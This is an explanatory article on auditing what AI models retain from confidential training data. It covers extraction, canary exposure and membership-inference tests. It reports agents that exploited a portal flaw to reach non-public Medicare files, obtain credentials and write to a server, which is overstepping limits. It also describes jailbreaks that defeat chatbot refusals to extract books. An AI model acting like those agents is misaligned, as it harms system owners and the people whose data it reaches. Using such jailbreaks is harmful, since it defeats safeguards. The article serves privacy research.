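# Auditing what a trained AI model retains from confidential data it should not have seen

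## How confidential data gets into a model and what an audit has to find out

An AI model learns by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, in response to training data. If confidential material gets into training by mistake, the organisation responsible can delete every copy of the files, but the model's weights may still carry something from them. Retention is a neutral term for whatever a model carries from a record, meaning one unit of confidential data, such as a patient's entry, a document or a password. Computer security researchers, census statisticians and machine learning researchers have all studied how to measure and limit retention, but they disagree about what should count as retention.

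### The agent incidents of 2026

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally reached non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that publishes aggregate figures about Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own with tools such as a web browser. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that this agent's task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent got in through a flaw in the portal's public reporting interface. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, and it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10, nearly twelve weeks after the access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)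 takes these dates from government papers.

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first public statement, which described the material as "aggregate health statistics and internal file names". In its September email to the government, as Information Age quotes it, OpenAI disclosed more, saying that the model had read portions of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and written a small test file to the server. The email also said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. But EconoTimes reported in October that, by OpenAI's own account, the model did obtain credentials. The email is more direct evidence of what OpenAI told the government in September, though OpenAI may have revised its account since. An auditor would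 want to establish whether the model obtained credentials, because a password is the kind of short, unguessable string that a model can memorize whole.

Australian officials objected strongly to the access but played down the sensitivity of the data. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, as reported in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

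On September 25, OpenAI disclosed a milder case involving American sites. Its models had accessed information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, and data from the US Census Bureau. According to the company, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026), the information was publicly available, and OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials and no access to SEC accounts or non-public information. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce and elsewhere studied traces that agents had left in a Portuguese web archive and on urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for malicious content. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's account some support, reporting failed hacking attempts but no case in those data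 of an agent obtaining anything non-public. If these findings are right, a model trained on the American sessions could have learned only public information from them.

Whether a model retains the data depends mostly on what happened to the sessions afterwards. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the access as happening "during internal training and evaluation". Training changes a model's weights, while evaluation leaves them unchanged. An evaluation session can still matter later if the company saves the transcript and trains on it. A short search in early December 2026 found no statement from OpenAI on whether it had used the Australian sessions to update a model or had set them aside.

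### Other ways in

Agents are the newest route for confidential data to get into a model, though the older routes carry far more data. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta found behaviour similar to that of OpenAI's agents once they looked. EconoTimes mentions agents that read confidential company files at Indian businesses during testing.

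Confidential data can get into a model through scraping, the bulk collection of text and code from the internet. Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked passwords and keys, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reported 221,303 distinct credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. Among them were 8,594 working database logins and 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects, some of which appeared to belong to healthcare and payment applications. These counts don't show which models trained on the datasets or whether any model retained a key.

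Confidential data can also enter a model through user conversations. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. Seetharaman and colleagues wrote that enterprise data is not eligible for training at OpenAI, and that the company strips names, contact details and metadata from consumer posts before training on them. Three people familiar with the company's practices told them that the stripping may be incomplete. OpenAI's agents had already exposed user data in another way, by posting 53 images from ChatGPT users online. The agents had the images because the company uses such data in training. This kind of anonymization also does little to protect a secret that looks like ordinary content, such as an account number in the middle of a sentence.

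Confidential data can travel through more than one of these routes. Ayrey traced a working key for Amazon's cloud service, belonging to a Brazilian lending company, to somebody who had pasted code into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in a public collection of chatbot conversations, which other datasets then copied, leaving about 18 copies of the key in circulation. Removing the key from one dataset would have left it in the others.

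### Logs and weights

A provider that receives confidential data usually stores copies of it in conversation logs, backups and training files. The data may also have affected the weights of any model trained on it.

Even stored copies of confidential data are hard to police. The security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services, each containing its own trackable secret, and watched for anyone using the secrets. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that at least three providers had leaked secrets without knowing it. One AI lab had followed secret links from roughly two-thirds of the prompts marked "zero data retention", a setting that is supposed to stop the provider from keeping the text. A stored copy can at least be erased once someone finds it. "Retention" in that setting refers only to copies on a disk, and the Dragos results don't show what any model learned.

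Weights offer nothing comparable to erase, for reasons that lie in how training works.

### What training does to the weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights are the adjustable numbers in the function, and large models have many billions of them.

Training works by reducing the loss, a score of how badly the model predicts a text. If the model assigned probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −log₂ *p* bits. This is zero when *p* is 1, 1 bit when *p* is 1/2, and about 10 bits when *p* is 1/1000. The loss on a whole passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

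For each weight, the training program works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

It repeats this many thousands of times, each time with the next batch of text. Real systems average the gradient over many passages at once and use more sophisticated step sizes, but the principle is the same. Training on a record shifts billions of numbers by tiny amounts, on top of the shifts from everything else, and later batches shift them again. The record is never stored in a particular place, so nobody can open the weights and look it up, and deleting the source file doesn't undo the changes to the weights.

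A single record often more or less vanishes in this averaging, because most of what lowers the loss is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual layout of a form. A change to the weights that captures one of these patterns improves predictions on millions of passages. Nothing else in the data helps to predict a random number, so the only change that lowers the loss on it is one that makes those particular digits more likely after those particular words. Few other passages contain the same words, so the rest of the training does little to reverse that change. Given enough weights and enough repetitions, the model ends up assigning the number a high probability, and researchers then say that it has memorized the text. Rarity alone doesn't guarantee this. A number that appears once among trillions of tokens may leave an effect too small for any known test to find, and a key that appears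 eighteen times is more likely to be memorized than one that appears once.

The stage of training at which a record arrives also matters. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, covers trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and typically goes over most of them once or a few times. Most scraped secrets enter at this stage. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of examples, chosen to teach the model a task or a style of answering, and often goes over them several times. A stray record makes up a much larger share of a fine-tuning set, and less training follows that might overwrite it. In reinforcement learning, which companies use to train agents, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model learns to produce its own actions,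 so whether a document it only read along the way leaves any trace is a separate problem.

### A clinic's file

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer patients' questions for a clinic, and somebody copies the wrong folder into the training set. The folder holds a file of 1,000 patient records, each with a random nine-digit identifier and a yes-or-no diagnosis for one disease. The company discovers the mistake after deploying the model and deletes every copy of the file it can find. The clinic wants to know what the model still retains from the records.

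Retention of an identifier is easier to test than retention of a diagnosis. There are a billion possible identifiers, so a model with no information about a given one would have a loss of log₂(10⁹), or about 29.9 bits, on it. If the loss on a patient's identifier is 2 bits instead, the model must have learned it from somewhere, and if the clinic never published its identifiers, the file is the obvious source. The diagnosis contains at most 1 bit of information. A random guess is right half the time, and if only one patient in ten has the disease, answering "no" for everybody is right for 900 of the 1,000. A correct diagnosis from the model is therefore weak evidence that it retained anything. Yet the diagnosis is the more important field to test, because patients would mind a stranger knowing it, while the identifier by itself is nearly harmless.

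The model is large enough to hold the file. The identifiers and diagnoses together come to about 30,900 bits, which is under 4 kilobytes, while a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes.

### Three questions for an audit

**Did the record enter training?** The clinic's file was in the training folder, but that doesn't prove the model was trained on it. Companies filter their data, drop duplicates and sample from what is left, and a run may stop before it reaches every file. The auditor needs to know which records the training program processed, at which stage and how often. Finding this out may take a lot of work, even for the company. The review in which OpenAI found the Medicare incident covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. In late September, the company told Seetharaman and colleagues that its wider review would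 take months more.

Auditors can reach different answers about what the same model retains because they define retention differently. One might count the identifiers that the model can be made to output. Another might test whether the model's loss is lower on the clinic's records than on records it never trained on. A census statistician would want to know whether access to the model helps a stranger guess a patient's diagnosis. Some specialists think none of these tests is worth much unless the company limited each record's influence before training began.

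**Can anyone remove it?** The company can retrain the model without the file, or it can try to adjust the finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on the file. Either way, someone has to check the result by asking the second question again.

### What the auditor is allowed to touch

What an auditor can find out depends heavily on their access to the model. With query access alone, the auditor can type prompts and read the answers, as any customer can. Some services also return token probabilities, from which the auditor can calculate the loss. But commercial services normally use filters and train their models to refuse some requests. If the model refuses to give a patient's identifier, the auditor can't easily tell whether the identifier is absent from the weights or present but blocked by the refusal.

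An auditor who has the weights can run the model without the outer filters, compute the loss on any text, inspect gradients, and train the model further to see whether suppressed material comes back. With complete training logs, an auditor can determine whether the model was trained on the confidential file. The logs may also include copies of the model saved before and after that training. An auditor can have either kind of access without the other. A regulator might obtain the logs but not the weights, while anyone can download the weights of an open model even if its makers have published nothing about its data.

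The power to retrain is the strongest of all, because it lets the auditor build a reference model, trained in the same way but without the clinic's file. Suppose the reference model gets 900 diagnoses right and the real one gets 960. A model can get 900 right without the clinic's data, so the extra 60 probably come from the file. Results also vary randomly between training runs, so one reference model is rarely enough. Retraining is affordable for a small fine-tuning run, but hardly anyone outside the company that built a leading model could pay to repeat its pretraining even once.

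In the Medicare case, the outsiders had very little to work with because the model was internal. According to ABC News, Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on September 22.

### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose the auditor queries the clinic's model and it produces 12 of the 1,000 identifiers correctly, each at the first attempt. Luck can't explain this, since the chance of guessing even one of the 1,000 this way is about one in a million. The model therefore retains at least 12 identifiers, and a better method could raise that lower bound to 50 or 500. The test can't determine whether the model retains nothing of the other 988 or the auditor used the wrong prompts.

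An upper bound is a limit that retention cannot exceed, whatever extraction method is used, including methods not yet invented. Failed extraction attempts can't establish one, however many there are. It requires an argument about the training procedure or the training data. The simplest argument, which always applies, is that the model can't retain more from the file than the file contained, in this case 1,000 identifiers and 1,000 diagnoses. This bound is correct but doesn't reassure the clinic, because it allows for the model having retained the whole file.

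The same crude argument could be very useful for the Medicare sessions. OpenAI's email reported "no evidence" of access to patient-level records, but the strength of that finding depends on the logs behind it. If the logs are patchy, the reviewers may have missed something, just as a failed extraction attempt may miss data that a model has retained. If the logs captured everything the portal sent back to the agent, they show the most that any model could have taken from those sessions, and patient records that never reached the agent could not have reached the weights by that route.

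## The view that a model retains what can be extracted from it

Security researchers usually define retention by the harm it can cause. A patient is harmed when a stranger reads her record, not merely when training on it changes the model's weights, so on this view a model retains a record if someone can extract it by querying the model. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, motivates this research with an example close to the clinic's case, in which a hospital trains a model on patient data and releases the model, and an attacker could then recover a particular patient's medical information. Carlini, who led several of the early extraction studies, therefore prompts models in whatever way extracts the most data and reports the results as lower bounds.

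Extraction is also unusually good evidence of retention. If a model with no search tool outputs a long random string from its training data, and the string wasn't in the prompt, it must have come from the weights. Accepting this doesn't require a theory of how the weights encode the string. Developers use similar tests. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) points out that the technical reports for Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 both treat memorization as the reproduction of training text.

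### Ranking a planted secret

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, wanted a number that developers could compute before releasing a model. Their method is to plant a canary, an artificial record containing a random secret, in the training data. After training, the tester computes the model's loss on the canary and on every other possible secret of the same form, then sorts them from lowest loss to highest. The canary's position in the list is its rank, and its exposure is:

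exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

For a nine-digit number, rank 1 gives the maximum exposure, 29.9 bits, and rank 1,000 gives about 19.9. A number that the model never saw could have any rank, and a rank halfway down the list gives an exposure of 1 bit. The formula comes from counting guesses. Someone guessing blindly needs half a billion tries on average, while someone working down the model's list needs as many tries as the number's rank. Exposure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two, plus one bit that the researchers added to simplify the formula.

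They used a ranking because the loss alone can mislead. Any decent model of English has a low loss on "Mary had a little lamb", whether or not it trained on that sentence. Comparing the loss on one random number with the loss on other random numbers avoids this problem.

In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it, with about 600,000 weights. Of the billion possible nine-digit sequences, the inserted one had the lowest loss, at 14.63 bits. The next lowest was 18.56 bits, for a sequence that differed by one digit.

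*Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks* (Carlini, 2019) describes a model that didn't output a secret number after the words "the random number is", but completed it correctly once the prompt included the first four digits. An ordinary user would not have noticed that the model had memorized the number. The model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, but the number begins with 2, so choosing the most likely digit each time failed immediately. An attacker can avoid this problem by keeping many partial numbers and extending the most probable ones first. In the *Secret Sharer* experiments, this search found a nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

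Carlini and colleagues also tested whether high exposure meant that an attacker could extract the canary. They trained many models on canaries drawn from about 2³⁰ possibilities. The search always recovered the canary when its exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The true maximum is 30, but they estimated exposure by fitting a curve to a sample of losses, which can overshoot.) An exposure of 15 or 20 therefore suggests that the model retained something about the secret, though this search wouldn't recover it.

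The same method works on secrets that nobody planted. The researchers trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, whose correspondence a US regulator had published. The exposure of ten social security and credit card numbers in the emails ranged from 10 to 52, and the search recovered three of them. Exposure was much lower in Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences in email. It was trained on more than a billion word sequences, and a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. For canaries as rare as one in a billion, exposure was negligible.

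The clinic's identifiers are random, so an auditor can treat each one as a canary after the fact. If the model had retained nothing, about one of the 1,000 would have an exposure of 10 or more by chance. One such identifier would therefore mean little, but forty would be strong evidence of retention. Exposure is little use for the yes-or-no diagnosis, because a model that never saw the file would reach the maximum of 1 bit for many of the patients.

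Researchers still use the measure. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned language models because it can detect slight retention that doesn't show in the model's generated answers.

### Giving the model the beginning

Exposure requires a list of alternatives to the secret, which ordinary prose doesn't have. For prose, researchers usually give the model 50 tokens of training text and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. They normally use greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable next token. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that many language models reproduce roughly 1% of their training data under this test.

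The rate rises with the size of the model. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, ran the test on 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, using Pythia, a family of open models built for research. The model with 1 billion weights reproduced 0.76% of them, the one with 2.8 billion 1.3%, and the one with 12 billion 3.07%. Carlini describes a 2022 study that controlled for the possibility that larger models are simply better at guessing how a text continues. It used models trained on different data, and these did not reproduce more of the text as they got larger.

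Repetition in the training data and longer prompts also raise the rate. In Carlini's account, a prompt of 500 words recovers much more than a prompt of 50. An auditor who holds the clinic's file can use a long run of its rows as the prompt and ask for the next identifier. The auditor would probably find more than a stranger who has never seen the file, but some of what the auditor finds might be impossible for the stranger to extract.

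Carlini also warns against reading too much into reports that a model memorized text it saw only once. In these studies, "once" means that the exact sequence appears once in the training data, but nearly identical text might appear a million times.

### How many queries an attacker needs

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, but most deployed models sample each token according to its probability, and users can repeat a prompt. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the 12-billion-weight Pythia model under greedy decoding matched 36 tokens of a training passage and then went wrong, because the correct next token was only the second most probable. After that, its output drifted further from the original. A greedy test would have recorded this passage as not extractable, but with random sampling the model produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time.

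Their alternative is to calculate how many queries an attacker needs. Let *q* be the probability that one query yields the secret, which is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its successive tokens. The chance that *n* independent queries all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a target probability *p* and solving for *n* gives:

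n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If *q* is 0.001, an attacker needs about 693 queries for an even chance of extracting the text and about 2,300 for a 90% chance. An auditor who can see token probabilities can calculate *q* without sending those queries, by running the known text through the model once. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the calculation to models that don't generate text strictly from left to right.

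The calculation also converts a loss into the number of queries an attacker needs, since *q* is 2 to the power of minus the loss in bits. If the loss on one of the clinic's identifiers is 2 bits, a single query has a one-in-four chance of producing that identifier. At 10 bits, an attacker needs about 710 queries for an even chance. If the model retains nothing about the identifier, the attacker needs 693 million queries for the same chance.

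The 2.8-billion-weight model's extraction rate on the Enron emails rose from 1.3% under greedy decoding to a maximum of 9.04% when Hayes and colleagues allowed for many queries. To check whether enough queries would produce any email, even one the model had not seen, they ran the same test on emails outside its training data. With 500,000 queries and a required success probability of 0.9, the rate was 0.3% for the unseen emails and 4.4% for the training emails.

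For an attacker with few queries, the greedy test can exaggerate the risk. At a required probability of one half, the sampling rate reached the greedy rate only after more than 17 queries per passage. Limiting how often each customer can query the model therefore gives a provider some protection. This protection is weaker for secrets that an attacker can check elsewhere, such as credit card numbers, because the attacker can discard hundreds of wrong answers and keep the right one.

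### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), the first large demonstration of extraction, recovered hundreds of verbatim sequences from OpenAI's GPT-2 without access to the training data. Each sequence appeared in only one training document, though perhaps several times within it. Carlini says that the team confirmed each one by searching the internet by hand and had time to check only 1,800 candidates, a third of which turned out to be memorized. The total of about 600 was therefore limited by the time available for checking, though people often quote it as a measure of how much GPT-2 memorized.

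Nasr and colleagues automated the checking. They had nine open models generate a billion tokens each and searched the models' published training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. This was a cautious threshold, because they had found no accidental overlaps longer than 25 tokens between the training data and news articles written after it was collected. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was memorized text, or between several hundred thousand and nearly three million different 50-token strings per model. Earlier attacks had apparently extracted large amounts of training data that nobody could identify as such.

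The model behind ChatGPT at the time, gpt-3.5-turbo, looked about 50 times more private than any of these. The researchers suspected that its chat training made it look that way. A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues whatever text it receives. Chat training teaches it to answer like an assistant, so giving it half a document no longer produces the other half, even if the weights still hold it. Asking the model to repeat a single word forever made it stop answering like an assistant and produce internet-style text. It then emitted training data 150 times as often as under earlier attacks. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200.

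Carlini describes almost all of that text as boilerplate that appeared in many places online. The checking method favoured such text because the team could confirm only what matched its nine-terabyte collection of public web data. If the model had printed a row from a private medical file, this method would have missed it. The clinic could identify the row by comparing it with the file.

### Books

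Long texts that many models have trained on allow a more thorough test. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability that the model would generate the second half of the window when given the first half. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

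Most models had memorized little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized much more of some. Passages that it would complete at least half the time covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages that it would complete at least 1% of the time covered 91%. At the 1% threshold, coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, was under 0.4%. Starting from just the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the researchers got the model to generate nearly the whole book.

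When the same procedure was run on books published in 2025, after the model's training had ended, no passage came close to the threshold except copyright notices and well-known quotations. Longer prompts, up to 800 tokens, revealed more of the books in the training data, but the gains levelled off and some passages never became extractable.

An average extraction rate can hide large differences between texts. Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3 as a whole, yet it had memorized essentially all of *1984*. The clinic can therefore take little reassurance from a developer's low average and needs a test of its own file. The high figures for famous books don't apply to the clinic's file either, because those books are copied and quoted all over the internet, while the file went into one fine-tuning run.

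Commercial chatbots add refusals and filters on top of the model. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book with an instruction to continue it word for word, and if that worked they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. Theirs made random changes to the instruction's spelling, capitals and word order until one version worked. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

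| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The shares count only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, and none of the models could continue even its opening. Most of the other books yielded 10% or less. The settings differed between models, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the four models.

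GPT-4.1's low figure shows how refusals can hide retention. The model refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. A request that the model had refused could succeed after a delay. The weights had not changed between attempts, so the first result measured the model's refusal behaviour as much as its memory.

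### Users who were not looking

All these attackers knew what they were looking for. In *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025) distinguish such attacks from cases where a user makes an ordinary request and gets somebody's private data in the answer. They tested two releases of OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. To imitate attackers, they took code from the training data, masked the email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys in it, and prompted the model to fill them in. To imitate ordinary users, they gave the model standard programming and mathematics problems and searched its answers for any sensitive string from the training code.

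With ten attempts per prompt, the newer release disclosed the masked item for 2.41% of the attack prompts, a rate 29% higher than the older release's. Accidental disclosure fell from 0.54% to 0.1%, and neither release disclosed a secret key by accident. The best attack on keys became more successful even though the newer training data contained far fewer keys. That data also contained far fewer email addresses, but more phone numbers. These comparisons rest on a few dozen disclosures among thousands of prompts, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. Some of the accidental disclosures may be harmless, since a placeholder email address that appeared in the training code would count as a match.

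Even so, accidental disclosure matters for a service with many users. The highest rate that Rabin and colleagues found for a single attempt was 0.05%, which would mean 500 disclosures in a million requests. To test for accidental disclosure, the clinic would send the model thousands of ordinary patient questions and search the replies for the 1,000 identifiers. Finding none would be little evidence that a determined attacker would also fail. In the *Secret Sharer* experiment, the planted number ranked first out of a billion and still didn't appear when someone typed the obvious prompt.

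### When extraction fails

Critics object that a failed extraction shows only that one particular attack failed, and past results support them. ChatGPT's model looked private until somebody asked it to repeat a word, and GPT-4.1 produced more of the book when researchers started from a different place. Fine-tuning can sometimes bring back text that a model had stopped producing. Extraction researchers concede the point, and Ahmed and colleagues call their own figures a loose lower bound. An auditor with the weights can get around refusals by computing the loss, but this can also miss retained text. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) built a model that passed the usual loss-based audits and still reproduced a text word for word when given one specially chosen prompt.

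Defenders of the extraction view reply that only realistic attacks matter. A patient is at risk from people with particular skills and budgets, and if none of them can get her diagnosis out of the model, it is hard to say how the weights harm her. Hayes and colleagues turn this into a rule under which a provider could estimate how many queries an attacker can afford and make sure that extraction would take more.

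This answer is reasonable as long as the company keeps the weights private and limits how often people can query the model. But it requires the auditor to attack as hard as a real adversary would, and many published tests use only one prompt format on one model. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that an attacker who combined different prompts, model sizes and saved versions of a model could extract up to twice as much. The answer is much weaker once the weights are public, because anyone can then keep a copy, query it without limit, and try again whenever someone publishes a better attack.

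## The view that a model retains a record if its presence can be detected

Privacy researchers often use a broader definition, in which a model retains a record if training with the record made it measurably different from the model that training without it would have produced, even if nobody can extract the text. The matching test is membership inference, which tries to determine from a record and a model whether the record was in the training data. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning. Suppose the records that were in the training data (members) are otherwise just like some records that weren't (non-members). Anyone who can tell the two groups apart better than chance must be getting the information from the model, so the model contains information about the records.

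The fact that someone is in a dataset can also be confidential. The clinic's file records whether each patient has a particular disease, so a stranger who learns that a woman is in the file learns that a doctor checked her for it, even if her entry is "no". According to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), the UK's data protection regulator and NIST, the US standards agency, both treat membership inference as a potential breach of confidentiality.

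The definition covers what extraction researchers count as retention, and more. A model that outputs a patient's random identifier has also revealed that the identifier was in its training data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) therefore classes membership inference as the most general form of leakage and extraction as a stronger attack. But membership inference, unlike extraction, requires the attacker to already have a candidate record to test, as Duan, Suri and colleagues point out in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). The people best placed to use it against the clinic's patients are those who could write out a patient's row themselves, such as an insurer that has the patient's identifier on a claim form.

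### Training with and without the record

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the comparison into a number. For a record *x* and some score of how well a model predicts it:

counterfactual memorization of x = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

The averages cover many models because any two training runs differ by chance. The score in their experiments was the share of a document's tokens that the model predicted correctly from the tokens before them. They trained 400 models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from the other 300, so they could use the same 400 models for every document. Training a new set for each document would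 have taken far too much computation.

A news item written in capital letters scored 0.65 because training on it raised the share of its tokens that a model got right by 65 percentage points. A notice about stock options scored under 0.04 because models could learn its wording from the many nearly identical notices in the collection. Some garbled documents also scored low because even the models that trained on them 60 times never learned them.

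This treatment of repeated text stops common phrases from counting as retained secrets, but it can also miss real ones. If the clinic's file had been in the training folder twice, leaving out one copy of a patient's row would change very little, and her score would be close to zero even if the model could reproduce her identifier. To avoid this, the auditor has to leave out every copy at once.

The company could run this experiment on the clinic's file by fine-tuning 100 models, each on a random half of the 1,000 records, so that each patient had about 50 models trained with her record and 50 without. If one patient in ten has the disease, models trained without a healthy patient's record would usually answer "no" and be right, which leaves her score little room to rise. Models trained without a sick patient's record would usually be wrong about her, so her score could rise a great deal,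 and the measure would be most sensitive for the patients whom disclosure would harm most.

### From a loss threshold to LiRA

Counterfactual memorization describes what a training procedure does on average, but an auditor usually has one finished model and wants to know about one record. The simplest membership test classifies a record as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. This mostly picks out text that any model predicts well, such as nursery rhymes.

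Duan and colleagues describe several corrections. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with the file-compression program zlib. Repetitive text compresses well, so a low loss on it counts for less. Another, called Min-k%, uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. A third subtracts the loss that a reference model gives the same text. If the clinic's model has a loss of 40 bits on a patient's row and a similar model that never trained on the file has a loss of 55, the 15-bit gap is evidence that the row was in the training data.

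The strength of that evidence depends on the record. One record's loss might vary by 15 bits between training runs by chance, while a gap of 5 bits would be very unusual for another. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which estimates the normal variation for each record separately. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, only some of which include the record. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the record's scores under the models trained with it and another to its scores under the models trained without it. The attacker then computes the record's score under the model being tested and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

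Suppose a patient's identifier has an average loss of 24 bits in reference models trained with her record and 30 bits in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 2 bits in both groups. The clinic's model gives it a loss of 25 bits, which is half a standard deviation from the first average and two and a half from the second. If the losses in both groups are normally distributed, a loss of 25 bits is about 20 times as likely if the model trained on her record as if it did not. The attacker declares her a member if this ratio exceeds a threshold, chosen according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

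LiRA's reputation comes partly from experiments under favourable laboratory conditions. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found it significantly less effective and less reproducible in realistic settings than earlier work had suggested. All the tests that rely on loss can also miss text that a model retains. Che, Xu and Yuan demonstrated this with a model that passed them and still recited a text.

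### What a detection is worth

Researchers often summarize a membership attack by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued that the important question is whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence, which averages like this hide. Suppose an attack is always right about 2% of people and guesses at random about the rest. Its overall accuracy is only 51%, but it fully exposes 20 of the clinic's 1,000 patients. Another attack could reach the same accuracy by doing very slightly better than chance on everyone, without identifying anyone with confidence.

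Something like the first pattern has appeared in medical data. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Knolle and colleagues of medical imaging models. The attack barely beat chance overall, but it could infer membership almost perfectly for some patients, disproportionately those from under-represented groups.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the share of members that an attack detects (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags only a very small share of non-members (a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less). Most earlier attacks did poorly by this standard, and LiRA was ten times as powerful at low false-positive rates.

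Even with a low false-positive rate, most of the people an attack flags can be non-members if members are rare. Suppose an attack detects 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a stranger applies it to a million people, of whom 1,000 are in the clinic's file. It flags 100 members and 999 of the other 999,000 people, so only about one flagged person in eleven is a patient.

A flag from this attack would be poor grounds for accusing a company of training on a particular person's record. It could still harm the person, because it raises the chance that she is in the file from one in a thousand to one in eleven, and an insurer might act on that. Suppose the clinic's auditor, unlike the stranger, had 1,000 records from the training folder and 1,000 comparable ones that were never in it. The same attack would flag about 100 of the first group and one of the second.

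### Why the attacks looked strong and then weak

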